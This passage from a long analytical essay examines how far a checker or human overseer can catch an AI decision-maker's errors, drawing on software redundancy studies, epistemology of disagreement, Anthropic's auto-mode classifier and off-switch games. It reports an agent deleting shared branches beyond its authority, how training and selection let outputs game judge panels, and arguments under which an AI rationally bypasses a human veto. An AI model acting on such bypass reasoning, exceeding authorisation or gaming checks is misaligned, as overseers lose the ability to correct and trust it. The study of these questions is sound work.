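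Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single very bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures the 48 programs produced. No group of three failed on more than 419. Most of the failures that remained after voting were probably shared, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes. Similarly, in Eckhardt and Lee's model, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely on inputs where more than half of all programs fail.

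The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination of agent, model and programming language. Knight and Leveson had published that specification, so the models may have seen it, or programs written for it, in training.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a wider test, which covered 224 programming problems, 12 models, five languages and three ways of wording the request. A program counted as reliable on a problem only if it passed every test. Majority voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

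Both experiments with language models support Knight and Leveson's finding that separately written programs do not fail independently. They also show that redundancy can still help, because programs that share many mistakes can correct the rest. This benefit only partly extends to a weaker checker. The programs in these votes were often about equally good, so a majority could safely overrule any one of them. A much weaker checker should influence the result only if its catch rate is high enough, and shared mistakes lower that rate.

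### Measuring dependence with planted errors

To find out how far a checker shares the decision-maker's mistakes, we need something to compare its catch rate with. Ghanem proposes planting errors, which means putting known mistakes into the material without using the decision-maker to produce them. The coincident-failure ratio is then

ρ = miss rate on the decision-maker's own errors / miss rate on planted errors.

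A ratio of 1 indicates independence. A ratio above 1 means the checker is worse at catching this decision-maker's errors than other errors, and a ratio below 1 means it is better. Ghanem proposes the measure but reports no experiment using it.

Suppose an evaluator plants errors evenly across the easy and hard questions in our example. The checker that struggles with the hard questions misses 20% of the planted errors and 78% of the decision-maker's own, so its ratio is 3.9. An evaluator who looked only at the planted errors would report a catch rate of 80%, though the checker catches 22% of the errors the decision-maker actually makes.

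The ratio depends heavily on where the evaluator puts the errors. If all of them were in the hard questions, the same checker would miss 92% of them, and its ratio would be 0.84. The checker would then look better than independent, even though neither it nor the decision-maker had changed.

This pair is independent within the hard questions and within the easy questions. The dependence appears only when we combine the two groups, because both processes do worse on the hard questions. So a ratio above 1 may mean only that the decision-maker's errors are harder to spot than the planted ones, and it doesn't prove that the checker works like the decision-maker.

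Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each type of fault, since a checker might be independent on one type and not on another. Nogueira and colleagues similarly analyse ordinary tests and edge cases separately. These breakdowns help explain where the dependence comes from, but the benefit of a check depends on its catch rate across the full mix of cases the decision-maker will face.

### Why a different vendor is only a proxy

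Measuring independence is laborious, so organisations often judge it by who does the checking. IEEE 1012, a standard for software verification, defines a checking organisation as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model. Even models from different vendors may have learned from much the same public code or descend from the same base model.

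The evidence supports the objection. In the 1986 experiment, every common fault that Knight and Leveson examined occurred in programs from both universities. In the repetition, Ron and colleagues compared pairs in which both programs had failed at least once. When the same agent system wrote both programs, 34 of 52 pairs (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. When different systems wrote them, 87 of 158 pairs (55%) did. Using different systems therefore reduced the overlap, but only by about 10 percentage points. Ghanem also cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

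The proxy can also understate independence. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely connected machines. The second copy let the system recover from 82% of software failures. Many of those failures happened only when a machine was in a particular state, and the two machines were rarely in the same state at once. Whether two programs are a useful check on each other therefore depends on the fault, and having different authors is neither necessary nor sufficient.

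A different method of checking is often a better sign of independence than a different name. A tool that detects illegal memory access while a program runs does not share a language model's tendencies, but it detects no other type of fault. If the specification is wrong, every method that compares the program with it will miss the mistake. Ghanem concludes that someone with authority over the system's purpose has to check the specification separately.

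### Too few errors to count

A good decision-maker makes few errors, which makes its checker difficult to evaluate. Suppose the checker catches 8 of 10 errors. Its estimated catch rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. If the checker also misses 20% of a very large number of planted errors, its coincident-failure ratio could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5. Ten errors are therefore too few to distinguish a checker that complements the decision-maker from one that shares many of its mistakes.

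Estimating an 80% catch rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 errors. A decision-maker with a 5% error rate makes that many in 5,000 cases, but one with a 0.1% error rate takes 250,000. Someone also has to establish the right answer in every case. Examining only the cases the checker objected to would save a lot of work but would not reveal any errors it missed.

Planting more errors makes the estimated miss rate on planted errors very precise but leaves the miss rate on the decision-maker's own errors as uncertain as before.

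A long run without failures is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still have about a 1% chance of passing all 4,600 tests (0.999^4,600 ≈ 0.01).

Testing two systems to that standard and multiplying their failure rates gives a coincident failure rate of one in a million only if the systems fail independently. Confirming that rate directly would take about 4.6 million tests without a coincident failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

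An evaluator can collect errors faster by using harder cases or an earlier, weaker version of the decision-maker, but then has to argue that the result applies to the original cases and models. Ghanem advises measuring the ratio again whenever either model changes, so an update to the decision-maker can make the estimate obsolete before anyone has found enough errors to make it precise.

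## Why does a check add little when the decision-maker contains it or judges it?

The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment never discussed their work, so their shared mistakes arose by accident. A decision-maker can also make a check less independent by guessing the checker's verdict instead of asking for it, choosing what the checker sees, ruling on the checker's objections, or learning which answers pass the check.

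### Screening off

Suppose first that the decision-maker makes perfect use of its information. Let Y be the right answer, D everything the decision-maker knows, and V the checker's verdict. D screens off V if

P(Y | D, V) = P(Y | D).

So for someone who knows D, learning V doesn't change the probability of any answer. The best choice given D is still the best choice after learning V, so the two sides of Good's inequality are equal and the verdict adds no value.

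The statistician David Blackwell developed a general theory of such comparisons in the early 1950s. If someone could produce V from D by adding noise unrelated to Y, then D is at least as useful as V for every decision that depends on Y, whatever the stakes. Blackwell also proved the converse, that if D is at least as useful as V for every such decision, then V is statistically equivalent to a noisy copy of D. Someone who already has D gains nothing from also seeing a noisy copy of it.

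A checker can be 80% accurate without contributing anything. Suppose it copies the decision-maker's yes-or-no answers but flips one in six at random. The table compares it with the independent checker from the earlier sections over 6,000 questions, 300 of which the decision-maker gets wrong.

| | Noisy copy | Independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Errors it objects to, of 300 | 50 | 240 |
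| Correct answers it objects to, of 5,700 | 950 | 1,140 |
| Chance the decision-maker is wrong after an objection | 5% | 17% |
| Chance the decision-maker is wrong after agreement | 5% | 1.3% |

The noisy copy objects to right and wrong answers at the same rate, one in six, so the decision-maker's chance of being wrong is 5% whether or not the copy objects. The copy's verdict would still be useful to someone who couldn't see the decision-maker's answer.

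### When a second look at the same evidence helps

Real decision-makers don't use their information perfectly. The philosopher David Christensen gives an example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people split a restaurant bill and add a 20% tip. One of them works out in his head that each share is $43, and his friend gets $45. Both can see the bill, and they have been right equally often in past disagreements. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider the two figures about equally likely.

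By the definition above, the bill screens off the friend's verdict completely, because it settles what each person owes. But the diner has only his own calculation from the bill, which doesn't screen off the friend's verdict because it may contain a slip that the friend didn't make. A checker can therefore help without new information, as long as it reasons separately.

Whether one fact screens off another can also depend on who is reasoning. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011), Christensen imagines being given an algebra problem during a trial of a drug that damages people's algebra without their noticing. There is a 50% chance that he has taken the drug. He should therefore be much less confident in his answer than usual, although anyone else working on the same problem can ignore whether he took it.

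A decision-maker that goes over the same evidence again can catch its momentary lapses but not errors caused by a faulty method. Suppose 30 of its 50 errors are random lapses and the other 20 come from a rule it has learned wrongly. Repeating the work would expose most of the 30 and none of the 20, so it would catch at most 60% of the errors. Experiments can measure how close AI models come to that rate when they review their own answers.

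### Predicting the checker's verdict

To save time, a decision-maker may predict what the checker would say instead of asking it. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes a case that helps test this shortcut. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent looked up the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

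If the agent had first considered whether the user would approve, it would probably have predicted approval, because it would have relied on the same reading of the request. The imagined check would have repeated the mistake, just as Wittgenstein's imagined load test repeats any false belief about the material.

The agent computes the prediction from D, so the prediction adds no information beyond D. Making the prediction can still help an imperfect reasoner, since thinking about the user might remind the agent that colleagues also work on the server. But the agent can't learn something this way that only the user knows.

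A prediction can be very accurate and still catch nothing. In the penicillin example, if one mother in 100 knows of a reaction that isn't in the records, a doctor who always predicts that the mother has nothing to add is right 99% of the time but misses every one of those reactions. Asking her helps only in the 1% of cases where the prediction is wrong.

The better a decision-maker can predict its checker, the less it gains from asking. If it could predict every verdict with certainty, it would gain nothing from hearing the real ones. This is the starting point for what AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. An imperfect decision-maker can overestimate how well it predicts, but it could test this by asking the real checker about a random sample of cases and counting the objections it failed to foresee.

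### Choosing what the checker sees

A real checker often sees only what the decision-maker gives it. If an agent reports that it has removed the old branches as requested, the user reads the agent's interpretation of the request instead of a list of what it deleted. Even a very capable user can't object to a deletion that the report leaves out.

The decision-maker's account can also affect a checker that has all the evidence. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five language models as checkers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's requirements or failed exactly one. The checker also saw customer reviews, which always included the one that exposed any error.

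The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the "procedural trace", the assistant's account of how it reached the recommendation. Every checker judged each recommendation with no trace, with a four-step summary, with a detailed trace that went through every requirement, and with a more elaborate trace in which the assistant claimed to have verified the requirement that the wrong restaurant failed.

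An impressive trace made checkers reject more correct recommendations. The false alarm rate rose from 39% without a trace to 60% with a detailed one. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, it rose from 58% without a trace to 96% with the most elaborate one, while two Claude models changed much less. Checkers still rejected more than 99% of the wrong recommendations whichever trace they saw, and 98% of those rejections named the requirement that the restaurant failed.

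In about 60% of the false alarms, the checkers wrote that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. When the researchers labelled each review with its restaurant, this complaint disappeared and Qwen's false-alarm rate fell from 96% to 65%. But in three of the five models, false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed. In many of the remaining rejections, the checkers treated a requirement as unmet because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

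These false alarms would be especially harmful for our decision-maker, which is wrong only 5% of the time. At the rates above, the share of objections that are justified falls from about 12% without a trace to 8% with a detailed one. Chen and colleagues calculate that, if half of the recommendations are wrong, a detailed trace is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 5% are wrong, the same calculation raises that threshold to about 285 times.

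Qwen's reported confidence didn't help to identify its mistakes, averaging 94% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it rightly accepted one. The study tested only errors that the checkers could see, so we don't know from it whether a persuasive trace would hide an error that takes some effort to find.

### Hiding the agent's explanation from the checker

Keeping the decision-maker's explanation from the checker can limit framing. Anthropic does this in Claude Code's auto mode, where a Claude model serving as a classifier decides whether to block the agent's risky actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's prose or the results of earlier commands, so the agent can't persuade it that a deletion is safe.

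Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. When it was given the agent's prose and the results of its commands, it performed worse on a set of "overeager" actions, where the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. When it was given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs on the side of blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic published these error rates:

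| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 | Real overeager actions missed, of 52 | Artificial data thefts missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With both stages, the classifier is about 200 times as likely to block an overeager action as a harmless one. By the condition for overriding a decision-maker, blocking reduces the number of wrong outcomes if more than about 0.5% of actions are dangerous. With the first stage alone, more than 8% would have to be dangerous. The real threshold is probably lower, because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do the task, while some harmful actions can't be undone.

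In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The agent that deleted the branches made a similar mistake. Hiding the agent's explanation from the classifier stops the agent from passing on its misreading, but the classifier reads the same ambiguous message and can misread it independently.

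We can treat the artificial data thefts as planted errors and estimate the coincident-failure ratio. The classifier missed 17% of the agent's own overeager actions and 5.7% of the thefts, which gives a ratio of 3. The 17% comes from only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and the ratio between 1.6 and 5. The ratio may also be high because data theft is easier to recognise than overeagerness.

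Anthropic later gave the classifier more facts about the user's project, such as whether a code repository was public. The classifier gets these facts from the project itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what the agent chose to look up. The company reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that changes of this kind reduced the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Reynolds points out in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) that nobody measured whether the change made the classifier's errors overlap less with the agent's. He recommends testing the classifier and the agent on the same cases.

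Anthropic also compared the classifier with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, without telling them, replaced one request for permission in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful in ordinary use. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in the result.

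### Judging an objection by the reasoning it disputes

Even a well-informed objection won't correct an error if the decision-maker dismisses it with the same reasoning that caused the error. Suppose an agent plans to delete some old branches, and a checker tells it that colleagues may still need them. The agent reasons that the user asked it to delete old branches and that these are old, so the checker must have misunderstood. If the agent treats every objection this way, none of its errors will be corrected, even if the checker catches 40 out of 50.

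Christensen's Independence principle forbids this. It requires me to judge how much weight someone's opinion deserves in a way that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief". Otherwise, he argues, a non-expert could dismiss any number of experts on the grounds that they had reached the wrong conclusion. The philosopher Richard Foley comes close to accepting such dismissals. In a passage Christensen quotes, Foley writes that someone who disagrees with me has, "by my lights", become unreliable, unless I have special reason to think they are better placed to judge.

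Independence allows the decision-maker to use other evidence about the checker, such as its track record, its training or whether it is impaired. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) extends the idea to advisers who are better or worse than oneself. For our decision-maker and its 80% accurate checker, the relevant number is the 17% chance that an objection is justified. The decision-maker may also use its own calibrated confidence, because that reflects how often such answers are right and doesn't depend on the disputed argument.

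Brauer notes in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that the principle could exclude either one particular episode of reasoning or all reasoning of that type. If it excludes only the original episode, an AI could rerun its argument in seconds, reach the same mistaken conclusion and count that as fresh evidence against the objection.

### Does Independence discard good evidence?

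Thomas Kelly objects that people who follow Independence end up ignoring their original evidence. In Christensen's presentation of the argument, two equally reliable thinkers, Right and Wrong, share evidence that supports a 20% probability for some claim. Right arrives at 20%, but Wrong misreads the evidence and arrives at 80%. Kelly says that if they give each other equal weight and settle on 50%, the important difference between them disappears, even though only Right reasoned well.

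Christensen replies that responding properly to a disagreement is only one part of being rational. Wrong's evidence still supports 20%, so he is still making a mistake at 50%. Right reasoned correctly and then received misleading evidence when someone who is usually reliable disagreed with her. She was not irrational to take that disagreement into account.

Compromising also makes beliefs more accurate on average. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, squares the difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If such claims turn out to be true 20% of the time, Right's expected score is 0.16 and Wrong's is 0.52, for an average of 0.34. If both move to 50%, each expects 0.25. That is worse for Right but much better for Wrong, so someone who doesn't know which of the two they are should prefer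 to compromise.

Compromise helps much less in Kelly's second example. Wrong starts at 70% and Wronger at 90%, while the evidence still supports 20%. Settling on 80% improves their average Brier score only from 0.53 to 0.52. Christensen denies that his view makes 80% rational, because it describes how to respond to a disagreement and can't undo a mistake both people have already made. Like Eckhardt and Lee's programs, the two thinkers can correct each other only where their mistakes differ.

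### Does it give weight to foolish critics?

Conciliationism is the view that we should often move towards those who disagree with us. In *More hope for conciliationism*, Justin (2025) writes that it has had a mostly negative reception and lists Jennifer Lackey among the critics who argue that it relies on false principles. A natural worry is that if I can't use my own reasoning to dismiss a critic, I may have to take foolish objections seriously. But if the friend at the restaurant had said that each person owed $400, surely the diner wouldn't need to treat this as a reason to doubt his own arithmetic.

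He can dismiss it without relying on that arithmetic, because $400 is more than the whole bill. He could also dismiss it if the friend were drunk or usually wrong about such things. Independence doesn't mean that every critic deserves equal weight. A critic who objects as often to correct answers as to wrong ones deserves none, like the noisy copy in the table.

This reply makes the principle more plausible but also less protective. If the AI's error rate is 0.1%, only about one in 250 objections from our 80% accurate checker is justified. The AI could ignore nearly all of them on statistical grounds without violating Independence, because the principle rules out only one bad reason for ignoring an objection. Someone would still have to investigate the objections to find the justified ones.

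Conciliationism also applies to itself, since many philosophers reject it. Christensen told 3:16 AM, an online magazine, that this makes him less confident in the view, though probably not by as much as the view requires.

### Learning to pass the check

Training a decision-maker on a checker's objections can reduce its error rate but make the check less useful. Suppose developers identify our checker's justified objections and train the decision-maker to correct those 40 errors. The error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the 10 remaining errors are the ones the checker missed, so its catch rate for this decision-maker is now zero. The checker would still catch 80% of planted errors, and the coincident-failure ratio would rise from 1 to 5.

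Training can do much more damage if it doesn't first work out which objections are justified. A decision-maker that learns to satisfy the checker on every yes/no question ends up giving the checker's answers, and its error rate rises to 20%. In longer work, such as an essay or a program, it may instead learn to present its mistakes in a form the checker accepts.

A check used in training also can't respond to anything that happens later. Reynolds gives the example of a model that learned arithmetic with the help of a checker. The model may add correctly, but its training can't establish whether a figure published today is accurate. It keeps what it learned from past corrections, but catching a new mistake requires another check.

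A panel of checkers can help when an answer that fools one of them doesn't fool the rest. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyse panels of AI judges that score answers. They divide each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. Averaging the scores reduces the specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between the judges measures only the specific parts.

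Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error that they all make. Suppose three judges all give an essay 8 out of 10. The essay may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three judges overrated it by 3 points. The proof generalises this example. If we raise an answer's true quality by any amount and subtract the same amount from every judge's error on it, every score stays the same, and so does anything we could calculate from the scores. To tell the two possibilities apart, we need evidence from outside the panel, such as a verified solution, or further assumptions about the judges.

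Adding judges soon stops helping if their errors are correlated. Let J be the number of judges, σ² the variance of each judge's error and r the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's average error is

σ² (1/J + r (J − 1)/J).

If r is 0.5, four judges have 62.5% of the error variance of one, so they are equivalent to 1.6 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only two independent ones.

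Selection makes the shared error more harmful. Suppose an AI writes 32 answers and submits the one with the highest average score from those four judges. An answer can win because it is good or because the judges overrate it. Suppose also that true quality and each judge's error are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, as in Afrin and Shihab's simulations. On average, the winner then scores about 2.6 points above a typical answer, of which 1.6 points are real quality and 1.0 is error. All four judges share about 0.8 of that error, so their disagreement doesn't reveal it. If the AI chose from 1,000 answers, the total error would grow to about 1.6 points.

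The selected answer is still much better than a typical one in this example. Panels also helped when Afrin and Shihab tested real AI judges on school mathematics problems. A small language model that solved only about 3% of the problems in a single attempt wrote 32 solutions to each. A panel of five judges picked a correct solution for 10% of the 120 test problems, only 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single judges. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32, so the panel often picked a wrong solution when a correct one was available. This was one task with a very weak model, and the benefit could differ elsewhere.

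### Consulting its own record

A decision-maker might avoid some of these problems by asking how often its reasoning has been wrong in similar cases. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has proposed that an AI do this before overriding a person. He compares the AI to a ruler who sincerely believes people would be better off if he made all the rules. Rulers who thought this way have often done terrible things, so the ruler should refrain even though the idea seems good to him.

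In Turner's example, an AI assistant is about to wipe its boss's computer because it is 99% confident that the boss wants this. It first simulates its own reasoning with many possible bosses, whose real wishes it knows because it specified them. If it was right in only 300 of 1,000 simulated cases where it was equally confident about wiping a computer, it should act as if the probability were 30% and leave the computer alone. If its record were excellent, it could overrule the boss. Turner calls this approach calibrated deference.

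The proposal fits Independence well, because the AI judges its reliability without relying on its argument about this particular boss. Christensen's drug trial is similar. He has watched recordings of himself confidently defending wrong answers after taking the drug. The recordings give him a reason for doubt that rechecking his algebra could not provide.

But the AI has to decide which cases count as similar. Suppose the agent that wants to delete the branches has been right about 98% of this user's requests, 85% of irreversible actions, and 40% of irreversible actions on shared systems after a vague request. The 40% figure seems the most relevant. But the agent wants to delete the branches because it mistakes a vague request for a clear one, and the same mistake may lead it to justify the deletion with the 98% figure.

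Narrower groups also contain fewer cases. If the 40% comes from two correct decisions out of five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 77%. A wider group gives a more precise estimate, but that estimate may be less relevant to the present case.

Another difficulty is that the AI invents the simulated bosses using its own model of people. One reader of Turner's proposal gave the example of an AI that wrongly assumes people simply want the world to be in some particular state. Every boss it simulated would have wishes of that kind, and the AI would understand them all correctly, so no one could detect the false assumption from its excellent record. Turner agreed that such assumptions make him pessimistic about simple implementations of the idea, which he had presented as exploratory.

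A record of decisions about real users, who can want things the AI didn't expect, would be better evidence. Someone other than the AI could also define the groups in advance, using features that don't depend on how the AI interprets a request, such as whether a command deletes files from a shared server. Anthropic has a stricter rule for sending private data outside the user's systems. Anthropic says the classifier should never approve this, so a user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The agent's confidence then makes no difference, but the classifier still has to recognise that the data is private and the destination is outside the user's systems.

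## Should a stronger AI accept correction from a weaker overseer?

A rule that overrides an agent's confidence works only while the agent leaves the rule in place. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to remove obstacles to it, including an off switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would have a reason to leave the switch alone.

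### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and an AI that tries to do what is best for her. The AI is considering an action whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. She knows U, but she can't fully describe her preferences to the AI, so it has only a rough idea of U.

The AI moves first and has three options. It can act without consulting her, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the AI off, which yields 0. Both players receive the same payoff, so the AI places no value on its own survival. It should wait only if her choice is likely to be better than its own.

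Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action worth U. The AI's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus the best it can expect without her:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

Theorem 1 of the paper assumes a rational human, who allows the action if U is at least zero and blocks it otherwise. Waiting for this human's decision keeps every good action and removes every harmful one, so Δ is never negative, however confident the AI is. Δ is positive whenever the AI thinks the action could either help or do harm. This is another case of Good's theorem, with the human's choice as the free evidence.

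*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

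The switch is useful to the AI only because the human's decision depends on U. If she pressed it at random, waiting for her decision would never be better than the AI's own best choice.

Corollary 1 concerns an AI that is certain of U. A rational human would then make the same choice as the AI, so Δ is zero. If she might make a mistake, Δ is negative. For example, if the AI is sure that an action is worth 10 and she blocks 1% of such actions, waiting for her lowers the expected value by 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

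Most cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the AI's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 then gives

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the human's approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that she overrides what the AI would have done alone. The first term is what the AI gains because her corrections depend on how good the action is, and the second is the loss her corrections would cause if she made them at random.

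If the human never errs and the mean is 10, the incentive is about 4.0 when σ is 20, 0.83 when σ is 10, and 0.04 when σ is 5. The benefit of asking therefore falls much faster than the AI's uncertainty, and soon even rare human mistakes outweigh it.

### A veto that makes more errors and does less harm

People do make mistakes, so suppose the human is much less reliable than the AI. An action is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05. If the AI acts alone, the average value is 9.5 − 5, or 4.5. Now give the human a veto, and let e be her error rate, which is the same for good and harmful actions. She lets through a share 1 − e of the good actions and a share e of the harmful ones, so the average value is

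9.5 (1 − e) − 5e = 9.5 − 14.5e.

This is more than 4.5 if e is below about 34%. The table shows the results over 1,000 actions if she is wrong 30% of the time.

| | AI acts alone | Human has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions carried out | 50 | 15 |
| Good actions blocked | 0 | 285 |
| Error rate | 5% | 30% |
| Average value per action | 4.5 | 5.15 |

The veto multiplies the number of errors by six but reduces the total harm, because it replaces 35 errors that each do 100 units of harm with 285 that each do only 10. A weak check can therefore be valuable even when it makes the system wrong more often.

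When we counted errors equally, a checker had to be 19 times as likely to object to an error as to a correct answer before its objections should prevail. Here a harmful action is ten times as bad as a blocked good one, so the requirement falls to 1.9. This human blocks 70% of harmful actions and 30% of good ones, a ratio of 2.3, which exceeds the requirement. The improvement comes from her judgement, because blocking 320 actions at random, the same number she blocks, would reduce the average value to 3.06.

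The example assumes that nothing happens when she blocks an action. If blocking one action meant taking another that was equally likely to be disastrous, the calculation would be different.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that this kind of calculation works for any belief the AI might have about U. It needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average harm if it isn't, and how often the human decides correctly in each case. This lets us treat her two kinds of mistake separately. A cautious overseer who blocks 40% of good actions and misses 5% of harmful ones raises the average value to 5.45, while a permissive one who blocks 5% and misses 40% raises it to 7.03. The permissive overseer does better here because good actions are much more common than harmful ones.

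The veto becomes harder to justify as harmful actions become rarer. In this table, the overseer is wrong 20% of the time, like the checker in the earlier sections.

| Chance that an action is harmful | Value if AI acts alone | Value with the 20% overseer | Highest overseer error rate at which a veto pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 34% |
| 1% | 8.9 | 7.7 | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 8.0 | 1.0% |

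Higher stakes can offset this. If harmful actions are 50 times rarer but each does 50 times as much damage, the limit in the last row rises from 1% to about 33%.

### Why deference is not guaranteed

The AI makes this calculation with its own estimates, and Neth argues that they can easily lead it to bypass the human. In his version of the hotel example, the assistant is more confident and thinks the hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. In Russell's version, where the assistant is only 60% sure that she wants the hotel, that limit is about 31%. The assistant tolerates far fewer mistakes in Neth's version because it is more confident, even though Alice is just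 as reliable.

It isn't hard to exceed 1.2%. The assistant might mishear Alice, or, to avoid seeming cheap, she might say she wants the hotel. Neth points out that people mislead others, and sometimes themselves, about their preferences.

This is consistent with Good's theorem, which implies that the assistant should always want to hear what Alice thinks. The theorem supports taking advice from an overseer but not giving her a veto, because deferring also means giving up the option of ignoring her answer. If her answers are misleading 2% of the time, deferring is worth 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40, because the assistant would book whatever she said.

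Neth's other reason is that an AI may not value learning. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a real AI will only approximate it. An AI that knows it might update wrongly can rationally turn down free evidence, as Skyrms's compulsive loser does.

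These arguments show that deference can fail, but not how often. Neth accepts that an AI might defer almost every time, but argues that a single failure could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible, and that misleading signals are too common to assume such failures are rare.

Developers might respond by making AIs less certain, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) offers some support for this. In its model, a human first tells the AI some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter she prefers in a risotto. The AI estimates her tastes from these comparisons, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer to her. If she sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for an AI that is certain of her tastes.

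They ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI received 30 comparisons, some of them mistaken. An AI that kept only its single best estimate of her tastes never deferred. Three methods that tracked the remaining uncertainty with varying precision made similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty seems useful. Benavoli and colleagues also show that if asking has any cost, an AI that is already certain won't defer even to a perfectly rational human, because it expects to learn nothing.

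But too much uncertainty can make an AI less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who makes the AI less certain than its evidence justifies. The AI became more willing to defer, but past a point it also did less good, and this loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that an AI will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. Developers therefore need the AI's confidence to match its evidence, which is difficult when the AI is estimating what people want.

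### When the AI knows something the overseer doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. In one example, an AI has written code to delete some files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the code in each.

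| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission and the user can't tell which code it has written, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. The best plan is for the AI to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. This raises the average to 1.75, because legacy code can do little damage and a user on version 1.0 would have blocked it even though it would have worked. So an AI that wants what the user wants can be right to act without asking her, even if she is perfectly rational.

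A better solution is to let the AI tell her which code it has written. She can then make the right decision in all four cases, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI can communicate everything it has observed, there is a best plan in which it always defers. Communication also helps in the penicillin example, but in the other direction, since the mother can tell the doctor about the rash and leave him to choose the drug.

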